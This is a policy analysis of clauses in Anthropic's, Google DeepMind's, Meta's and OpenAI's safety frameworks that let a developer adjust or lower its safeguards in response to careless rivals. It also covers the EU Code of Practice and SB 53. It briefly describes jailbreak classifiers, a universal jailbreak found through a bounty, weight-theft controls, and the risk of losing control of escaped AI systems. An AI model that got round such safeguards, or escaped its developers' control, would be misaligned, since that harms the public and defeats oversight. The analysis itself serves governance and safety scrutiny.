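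The commitments contain no condition about rivals, so a signatory's duty is the same whether or not other signatories comply, and whatever companies outside the agreement do. On paper, this is the simplest kind of assurance, in which many companies make the same unconditional promise at the same time.

In practice the promise was weaker than that, because the commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds. A company could set its thresholds by marginal risk, in which case a careless rival would make them harder to reach. It could also revise its framework later, as Anthropic did five months after the summit.

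### The 2024 footnote

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic listed the Seoul commitments among those the policy would help it satisfy. Version 2.0 dropped both the emergency exception and the rule against counting rivals' models. It added a different exception in footnote 18, which is attached to the paragraph on how Anthropic may change the policy.

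The footnote applies if another frontier developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic would require, and this poses "a serious risk for the world". In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

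| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other frontier developer |
| What the rival is doing | Scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Passing a capability threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards, at serious risk to the world |
| Why Anthropic may respond | AI can help to stop the catastrophe | Anthropic's own models would add little risk |
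| What Anthropic may do | Substantially loosen the policy's restrictions | Lower the safeguards that the policy requires |
| Role of governments | Anthropic must consult them | Anthropic need not consult them, but must press the US government to regulate |
| What Anthropic must disclose | Its case for acting, as far as possible | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own |

The trigger changed most. In 2023 Anthropic had in mind something close to a war emergency, while in 2024 an ordinary competitor with a capable model and poor safeguards could be enough. The permitted response did not clearly grow, since the 2023 wording, "a substantial loosening", was already broad. But the 2024 footnote sets no lower limit on the safeguards and does not require Anthropic to restore them if the rival improves.

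The footnote could remove the reason for a pause, though it does not mention pausing. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place, the company would have to find equally effective temporary measures. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of similar or greater ability until it met the ASL-3 security standard. If Anthropic lowered that standard to a level it already met, training could continue.

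Like METR's proposal, the footnote requires an admission of risk and a campaign for regulation. But METR wanted a developer to lobby before it invoked the exception and to invoke it only when nothing else had worked, whereas Anthropic could lower its safeguards first and make its case to the government afterwards. Anthropic's admission would also be milder, because a company can acknowledge that AI systems in general are risky without declaring its own scaling unsafe.

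Judging a company's decisions by how much risk they add has a further problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that terrorists need only one unprotected model, and that having one gives them a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Once a rival has released such a model, the chance is 2 percent whatever Anthropic does, so Anthropic lowers its own safeguards because doing so adds no risk. If the rival then added safeguards, they would achieve nothing, because the terrorists could use Claude instead. Each company can now truthfully claim to add no risk, although together they are responsible for all of it. The rival could have removed the danger alone before Anthropic lowered its safeguards, but now both companies have to act.

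Real models are not perfect substitutes, so Anthropic's marginal risk would rarely be exactly zero. The duty to press for regulation also partly addresses the problem, since a law could make both companies act at once. But the duty only requires Anthropic to make a case, and it could keep the lower safeguards if the government did nothing.

Version 2.0 did keep some protection against a standard that shifts with rivals' releases. Anthropic would assess a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by comparing it with the online resources of 2023, so a dangerous model that a rival released in 2025 would not make Claude seem less dangerous. The ASL-3 deployment standard for safeguards was less firmly fixed. It required Anthropic to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative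 to other available tools". If those tools include rivals' models, a careless competitor could make the standard easier to meet even without the footnote.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell whether the footnote's condition had been met. The capability thresholds were Anthropic's own, and a rival might never test its models against them. Rivals keep many of their safeguards confidential, so Anthropic would often have to guess whether they were "equivalent". Because the footnote also covers a rival on track to pass a threshold, Anthropic could act on a forecast. Anthropic did not say how strong its evidence would have to be.

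Anthropic alone would make the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Anthropic also promised to publish changes before they took effect, so a rival that read the policy would get some notice, though perhaps very little.

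Few people may have noticed the footnote when it appeared. Anthropic had promised to record any differences between versions in a changelog, but it left the new footnote and the two passages that the footnote replaced out of the changelog for version 2.0. The wording stayed the same in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where the footnote is numbered 17.

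People have since disagreed about what the policy had promised. When Anthropic replaced it in 2026, Karnofsky, who by then worked there, wrote that the company had "always had language" warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly describes the 2024 footnote but overstates the 2023 exception, in which Anthropic allowed for a reckless bad actor but refused to treat other companies' models as an excuse for its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead understates the exceptions. It describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, which leaves out the footnote.

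Some outsiders had understood the promise as unconditional. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees comparing the policy, on more than a dozen occasions, to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The commenter said none of them had described it as conditional on rivals adopting similar policies. Karnofsky replied to critics that his own writing had consistently presented these commitments as a route to government action and had generally discussed escape clauses. Both accounts can be true. Until someone points out an exception that few people have noticed, the promise reassures rivals as much as an unconditional one would.

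### ASL-3 in practice

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Perrigo called this the policy's first real test in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published in TIME. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that in the company's trials the model had helped novices with bioweapons tasks significantly more than Google search or earlier models had.

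Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the company had applied them as a precaution and might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The policy supported this precaution, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

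Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's main barrier to misuse as a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks. Perrigo reported that they had found one, and that Anthropic had fixed it and paid the discoverer $25,000.

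To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits would eventually force a thief to copy them so slowly that security staff would have time to notice.

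The burden seems to have been noticeable but manageable. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum it had expected the standard to require. The classifiers added "moderate compute overhead", which Anthropic did not quantify, and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic let vetted organisations with a genuine need, such as research on dangerous pathogens, apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

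Competition still influenced the design of the safeguards. Perrigo reported that Anthropic had tried not to make Claude less useful than its rivals for legitimate work. Kaplan said the company was concentrating on weapons that might cause a pandemic and was not trying to block every possible misuse. This can be good safety engineering as well as good business, since blocking too much drives away legitimate users for little benefit. It also shows that a company can respond to its rivals by adjusting its safeguards, without invoking a clause about competitors.

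Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state, along with any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that these people hardly affected the risk, because the weapons threat it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one.

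The argument may be right, but it concerns how attacks happen, not rivals. Anthropic could therefore lower a requirement through its ordinary power to amend the policy, with only the usual board approval and a changelog entry. The footnote committed Anthropic to admit the overall risk and lobby for regulation only if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival.

Anthropic appears never to have used the footnote. It did not mention the footnote in its ASL-3 announcement or the accompanying report, and it did not cite a rival's conduct as the reason for any change in the changelogs for versions 2.1 and 2.2. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that one developer pausing for safety while others pressed on without strong protections was a situation that had "not yet arisen". This does not prove that the footnote's condition was never met, because the footnote required only a dangerous, poorly protected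 rival, not a pause by any developer. But Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time in May 2025, so it had little need to lower them. It is unknown what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had not been ready and a less careful competitor had already released a similar model.

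## Google DeepMind, Meta and others: safeguards tied to what the industry does

Anthropic's footnote would have taken effect only if the company decided to use it, but other developers have made their rivals' behavior or models part of the ordinary rules of their frameworks. A company can adopt safeguards on the condition that the rest of the industry does too. It can also use a relative baseline, which judges a model's danger only by what it adds to the tools people already have, which may include rivals' models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made its adoption of safeguards conditional in February 2025. Seven months later it dropped that condition and began comparing its models with its rivals'. Meta included a relative baseline in its first framework.

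### Google DeepMind's condition on the industry

In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which had no condition about other developers. If a model came close to a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests, so that no model crossed the threshold unprotected. Industry practice appears only as a reference point in the descriptions of two of the lower levels of protection, one for security and one for deployment.

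In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, Google added an introductory passage saying that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. Google wrote that its own use of these safeguards would protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The Seoul commitments, which Google had signed nine months earlier, contain no such condition. Version 2.0 also softened the promise to pause. A plan for dealing with a model whose safeguards were inadequate now "may involve" a pause, whereas version 1.0 had required either a pause or extra measures.

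Google's reason for the condition concerns only "certain mitigations", but the condition covers all the protocols in the framework, including Google's tests of its own models. It is hard to see why those tests would lose their value if a rival did not test its models.

Google did not define "similar" or "relevant", and whether the industry has met the condition depends heavily on what those words mean. The thirteen organisations that Williams and colleagues counted in October 2025 included Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Lab, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If publishing a framework is enough and only the largest American companies are relevant, the industry had met the condition by then. If every company able to build such a model must match Google's protection, the industry has probably never met it, and Google would have had trouble checking.

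Google would also have decided for itself whether other companies had done enough. Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that could approve the company's plan when a model set off an early warning. It did not specifically assign this decision to any of them, and it gave no outsider a say.

With the words "may depend", Google committed to very little. It did not promise to adopt the protocols if others did, or to keep them until it had evidence that others had not adopted them. A rival could learn almost nothing from the sentence about how careful Google would be. The sentence makes more sense as an appeal, since Google described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively.

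### When one company's security is worth little

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, called the security of AI models "a collective-action problem". The argument is good when thieves need to steal only one company's weights.

Suppose five companies each have a model that could automate AI research, and a state's hackers try to steal all five. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success against a company with ordinary security and 5 percent against one with excellent security. These numbers are invented, and the attempts are independent.

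| Companies with excellent security | Chance that the hackers steal at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One | 94% |
| Four | 59% |
| All five | 23% |

The first company to improve its security lowers the chance of a theft by about 3 percentage points, while the last lowers it by about 37 points with the same effort. In terms of the assurance game, a company gains little from being careful alone, which raises the trust threshold.

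Google applied this reasoning most openly to its highest threshold, for models that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power might soon build something much more dangerous. Google recommended protecting the weights of these models at level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level of security may slow innovation considerably, and Google stressed that the whole field must adopt it.

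All this supports a common standard more strongly than it justifies any one company waiting for the others, because some company has to improve its security first. Google wrote that its own security might commonly exceed its recommendations.

### From a condition to a comparison

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released on 22 September 2025, no longer has the sentence about Google's adoption depending on others, so Google appeared to have withdrawn its competitor-dependent clause. The framework still includes the statement that the measures protect society only if all relevant organisations match them.

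But in the same version Google made rivals' models a factor in decisions about individual releases. Once a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google may release it if safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. For any such release, Google considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasoned, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Version 2.0 had no such comparison in its release rules, and its old condition was only a general reservation in the introduction.

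Google also changed the condition under which it might adjust its recommended security level. In February, its model had to be no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, Google changed the comparison to public models "that have weaker security applied", which lets it relax its security because a rival has protected a similar model less well.

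Another rule lets Google treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. The rule could become circular if other companies adopted it. Three companies might each secure similar models at level 2 when the recommended level is 3, and each could justify this by pointing to the other two.

These comparisons remain in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, which was still the latest edition in late September according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Google tightened other parts of the framework. It added lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also recommended stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that cross its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds.

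Competitors' releases do not affect whether a Google model crosses a misuse threshold, because version 3.1 of its framework compares the help the model gives an attacker with a world without generative AI. They may still affect how much protection the model gets. Suppose two identical Gemini models both cross the threshold, but Google finishes one when every comparable model is well protected and the other just after a competitor has released a model with hardly any safeguards. Google may decide that the later one needs less protection.

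The comparison with rivals' safeguards also applies only to misuse. For models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, Google's list of deployment considerations doesn't mention rivals, although the comparison of security levels still applies. This distinction seems right, because a terrorist who can't get help from Gemini may turn to another company's model, but a rival's failure to control its AI doesn't make Google's AI safer.

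Outsiders have little part in these judgements. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the rules for accepting risk don't require it to announce when a competitor's weak safeguards influenced the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, criticised the framework's limited external accountability because Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed" but doesn't say when, how or with what information.

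### Meta's test of what a model uniquely enables

Google's comparisons affect how much protection a dangerous model needs. Meta's affected whether a model counted as dangerous at all.

Meta (2025) began with a set of catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and worked out threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model reached the highest threshold, critical, if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta would then stop developing it. In the framework's appendix, Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", a definition Williams and colleagues reproduce.

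If a rival has released a model that can carry out the network attack and Meta then builds one that can do the same, attackers don't need Meta's model, so it isn't critical on this definition. It also doesn't fit the next threshold down, high, which would have barred its release. That threshold covered models that give an attacker significant help but do not enable any of the scenarios. Meta's leadership would have had to decide what to do with a model that enabled an attack, but not uniquely.

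When two companies release such models on the same day, the test oddly implies that neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the attack would still occur if either were missing. This problem is familiar in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who falls ill after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every operator liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and later weakened them because of a competitor.

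Meta also used a relative baseline to choose its list of outcomes. An outcome had to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. If a competitor's model counts as an existing tool, one careless release could therefore lead Meta to drop an outcome from the framework.

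The idea behind this is sensible, since a model that repeats what any chemistry textbook contains does not make anyone much more dangerous. Meta wanted to treat a capability as a risk only if it would lead to harm. But Meta also intended to keep publishing its models' weights, and a model that anyone can download becomes part of what is already available. For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighed the benefits of release as well as the risks. Williams and colleagues point out that this might lead Meta to release models with weaker safeguards, which other companies could then use as a reason to weaken their own.

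Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a successor that April, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Several models can contribute substantially to the same attack, so a rival's release no longer automatically takes Meta's model below the critical threshold. This is an improvement, but its size depends on whether Meta judges the contribution against a world that already contains the rival's model.

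Meta still takes other companies into account. It compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other developers', and may reassess safeguards as "industry practices evolve". It dropped a line from the 2025 framework that based a model's safeguards partly on those of existing models in the same class. Meta also promised to publish test results for both the new model and the reference class, which would let outsiders see some of the comparison. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release the model.

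Microsoft and Amazon used related wording in the frameworks they published in February 2025, from which Williams and colleagues quote.

| Developer | What it compares a model with | Whether rivals' AI models count |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now | Yes, at least those with open weights |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | Unclear |
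| Meta, 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Yes, by implication |
| Google, 2026, for misuse thresholds | A world without generative AI | No |

Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in six developers' frameworks. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not one of the six.

### How the bar can fall without a decision

A relative baseline moves whenever somebody releases a better tool. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with today's tools, and five companies follow the same rule, which lets them release any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to that chance. The first company's model raises it to 2 percent. The second company measures from there and releases a model that raises it to 3 percent. After the fifth release, the attacker's chance is 6 percent, and every company has obeyed the rule. If they had all measured from the original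 1 percent, the second model would have broken it.

None of the five had to invoke an exception, amend its framework or tell anyone that it was lowering its standards. Their staff may not have thought they were lowering them. A company that used Anthropic's old footnote would at least have had to acknowledge the overall risk, and OpenAI's 2025 clause requires a public acknowledgement. With a moving baseline, outsiders would have to notice for themselves that the same test now allows a more dangerous model than it did a year before.

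Fixing the date of the baseline prevents this. Anthropic did so in 2024 by choosing the online resources available in 2023 as its comparison for weapons risks. Google's comparison with a world without generative AI has the same effect on its misuse thresholds.

Comparing a new product with existing ones can be reasonable. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport regulation principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That rule becomes stricter as transport becomes safer. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

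### Five shares of a risk

The same difficulty arises when no developer's baseline changes. If each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If one developer stops, this falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent.

The total risk is nearly 10 percent, and each of the five developers can correctly say that stopping on its own would lower it by less than 2 percentage points, leaving four-fifths of the danger in place.

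A developer accused of using this calculation as an excuse can fairly reply that abstaining alone would remove only its own share of the risk, and that it alone would bear the burden of doing so. The calculation gives no reason to think that the other four would follow. The developer might add that its departure would leave the field to less careful companies, which could make the remaining risk larger than 7.8 percent.

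The reply shows that one company can't solve the problem by itself, but it doesn't show that a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable or that caution is pointless because others are reckless. If the other four developers posed no risk, a company that eliminated its own would reduce the total by 2 percentage points. With four risky rivals, it would still reduce the total by 1.8 points, so the rivals' risk removes less than a tenth of the value of its caution. In the example of the stolen weights, the weak security of the other four removed more than nine-tenths.

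Whether a competitor's carelessness justifies weaker safeguards therefore depends on the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues argue that accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, are likely to increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models. The risk of losing control of an AI also roughly adds up across companies, and could grow faster than that if several escaped models interacted. A competitor's carelessness is a poor reason for a company to relax its safeguards against either kind of harm.

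The excuse is better for deliberate misuse, but only under conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt will hold. Attackers must know that the competitor's unprotected model exists and be able to switch to it easily. Otherwise, an attacker might keep failing with a famous model until its developer lowers the safeguards because a more obscure model has none. Attackers must also gain nothing from using the two models together, which is unlikely if the models have different strengths.

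### What the EU Code and SB 53 allow

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. The Code clearly exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues thought it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

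The Code also reduces some duties, such as using independent outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This is almost the opposite of a lowering clause, because the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, which rules out a reckless competitor's model. The developer must also know the reference model well, which in practice favours its own earlier models over a rival's closed ones.

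California's SB 53 does not forbid a company from weakening its framework because of its rivals. A large frontier developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not restrict what the justification may be, so a company could cite its competitors' weaker safeguards. If the framework already measures risk relative to other companies' models, a rival's release can reduce what it requires without any change to the text, and the company then has no change to justify. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessment for each new frontier model, which might reveal the comparison.

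SB 53 doesn't let a company disregard dangerous information from its own model merely because a competitor's model would give the same answer. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes Claude and Gemini. The definition determines which risks a framework must address, but the company decides how strong its safeguards should be.

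## OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Like Anthropic's framework, it allows an exception when a rival is careless. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under three conditions, when a rival has a dangerous model without comparable protection. Like Google's and Meta's frameworks, it also builds comparisons with other companies' models into the rules themselves. Section 4.2 makes those models a factor in every decision about whether OpenAI's own safeguards are good enough.

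### The rules before April 2025

OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it limited the development and release of models by their level of risk. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Neither account mentions an exception for when rivals lack comparable safeguards. The change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the treatment of rivals among the changes in version 2. OpenAI called this change a clarification of its focus on marginal risk, so the company may already have been reasoning this way.

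OpenAI used to judge its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, an approach it later called flawed. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it can release a model that reaches the High threshold if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most decisions therefore depend on what OpenAI considers sufficient, which a rival's model can influence.

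### What OpenAI must confirm, and what it may then do

The clause in section 4.3 applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI defines these capability thresholds, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI may respond only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Anthropic's 2024 footnote, by contrast, also covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation or promise to publish its evidence that the rival's model is dangerous. An unreleased model would be especially hard to assess, since normally only the rival's staff can test it.

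If OpenAI confirms the trigger, it may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's biological weapons risk gives it no reason to relax its protection against cyberattacks. The clause doesn't mention lowering safeguards, but its conditions make sense only if OpenAI has that in mind. Read literally, the clause could also let a rival's High model justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model that had reached Critical in the same area.

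The first of the three conditions would probably prevent that, because OpenAI must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The second requires OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The third requires it to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said the third condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

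Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and two companies with identical clauses both start at 80. If one drops to 60 for reasons of its own, that condition allows the other to go down to 61. The first company cannot then use its clause to go lower, because its rival has stronger safeguards, so the decline stops after one step. If each company were free to undercut the other, the decline could continue to zero.

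The condition is much weaker when a rival has hardly any safeguards. If a third company scores 5, the other two may both go down to 6. A single score also can't capture the separate parts of OpenAI's framework, which deal with malicious users, models that misbehave on their own, and theft of the weights. A rival might block misuse well but guard its weights badly, and OpenAI does not explain how it would decide which company was more protective overall.

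The clause has no end date, and it does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

### Rivals in every ordinary decision

Under Section 4.2, OpenAI normally decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's capabilities, the harm they could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, OpenAI reviews other companies' models that have crossed its thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

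| | Ordinary decision (4.2) | Adjustment for a rival (4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever OpenAI assesses safeguards for a model past a threshold | After a rival has a dangerous, poorly protected system |
| Evidence about the rival | Any public evidence of its safeguards | Rigorous confirmation |
| Test of risk | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No meaningful increase in overall risk |
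| Minimum set by the rival | None | More protective than the rival |
| What OpenAI must disclose | Its reasoning for major releases, with possible redactions | That it is making the adjustment |

OpenAI's ordinary decision about whether its safeguards are sufficient could therefore bypass the conditions in the clause. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, OpenAI might decide that modest safeguards on its own model are enough. It would not have lowered any requirement, so it would have nothing to acknowledge under section 4.3.

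On a stricter reading of the two sections, OpenAI's specific rule for rivals without comparable safeguards takes precedence over the general instruction to consider the baseline. A high baseline could also be a reason for more care, if attackers might combine OpenAI's model with the rival's. But the framework does not specify whether a higher baseline should make OpenAI stricter or more lenient, and OpenAI says it generally focuses on marginal risk, which suggests leniency.

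The strict reading also needs a fixed standard. If the standard is vague, nobody can tell when OpenAI has gone below it, and the company can lower its safeguards without departing from it. The framework's lists of safeguards are only illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

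OpenAI partly makes up for this by promising to disclose, for major releases, its reasoning and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If a rival's model was decisive, OpenAI should therefore say so, unless it redacts the point to protect safety or intellectual property. Outsiders would find it harder to detect a rival's influence if it had only made OpenAI's staff slightly less cautious.

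### Who decides

Section 4.3 does not specify who decides on adjustments, so the framework's general decision process presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the panel. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not need their approval.

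Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has the preparedness team behind this process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

The people who would benefit from a faster release can also decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether an increase in risk is meaningful. The board is a real check on them, but it is part of OpenAI. A rival trying to predict how OpenAI would behave under pressure would learn more from the chief executive's character than from the clause's wording.

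### The criticism in April 2025

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, condensed the clause into two sentences. In the first, which critics focused on, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in the second it gave the conditions for doing so.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the line was a sign of a coming race to the bottom, and that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was referring to the companies' race to build superhuman AI in general. Goldman and Kahn quote neither critic on the three conditions.

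Marcus was right that OpenAI had made its requirements changeable. The conditions make the clause a poor tool for winning customers, since OpenAI would have to announce that it was weakening its protection against, say, biological weapons. But competition could still affect how OpenAI applies the vaguer words. A company losing customers to a less restrictive rival has a motive to find that an increase in risk is not "meaningful".

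Under version 2, OpenAI may release a Critical model even if no rival has released one, provided that its safeguards are sufficient during development and at release. The clause on rivals affects how strong those safeguards have to be. Goldman and Kahn overstated the rival's importance when they reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

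Other experts were more favourable, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new version but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Goldman and Kahn also noted that AI companies had published safety reports late or not at all, and that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without one because it did not consider it a frontier model. If a rival has not described its safeguards, a company applying the clause cannot easily confirm that the rival lacks comparable ones.

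### A rival's unguarded model for making pathogens

Suppose a rival releases a model that anyone can download and that gives novices real help in making a known pathogen, while OpenAI has an equally capable model with strong safeguards. Both models are High under OpenAI's framework, which measures the help they give against the tools available in 2021. The rival's release therefore can't move OpenAI's model below the High threshold and can only affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires.

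Lower safeguards would let OpenAI block fewer legitimate questions from biologists, use less computing power on monitoring and perhaps release models sooner. But it can get much of this without the clause. Under the framework, limiting access to trusted users is itself a safeguard, so OpenAI could loosen restrictions for a vetted vaccine laboratory and keep them for everyone else. Lower safeguards for the general public would mainly help OpenAI compete for users who don't want to be vetted or who would fail vetting.

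Suppose 100 people a year try to make the pathogen, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success with either model if nothing blocks them. Ninety use the rival's model. The other ten use only ChatGPT, because they haven't heard of the rival's model or can't run it. OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the company is considering cheaper safeguards that would stop 50 percent.

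| | Current safeguards | Cheaper safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks a year by the 90 using the rival's model | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Expected attacks a year by the 10 using ChatGPT | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 0.0905 | 0.0950 |

The cheaper safeguards raise the total risk by about 5 percent. OpenAI might call that small, but if an attack would kill 10,000 people, it means an average of 45 more deaths a year, which most people would call meaningful. The framework does not specify whether OpenAI should judge the increase by the percentage or by the number of deaths.

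If all 100 attackers would switch to the rival's model, the weaker safeguards add no risk and OpenAI meets the first condition. It also easily meets the third, since it still blocks half of the attempts and the rival blocks none. But OpenAI's remaining safeguards don't prevent any attacks, because every attacker uses the rival's model. If some attackers would not switch, the safeguards protect people, and lowering them makes the first condition harder to meet.

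The three conditions can therefore all be met at once, most clearly when safeguards on OpenAI's model no longer reduce risk by much. They can also be met when the particular safeguard OpenAI wants to remove never reduced risk by much, but then OpenAI could have removed it under the ordinary test of sufficiency, without reference to a rival.

The requirement that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is still useful when attackers can switch freely to the rival's model. It limits how far other companies with similar clauses could follow OpenAI in lowering their safeguards, and it leaves some protection in place if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model. The rival can do this if it offers the model only through its own website, but not if it has published the weights.

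By publicly announcing the adjustment, OpenAI would also tell attackers that a poorly protected model exists and that OpenAI has confirmed it is dangerous. Even if OpenAI did not name the model, people could probably guess which one it was.

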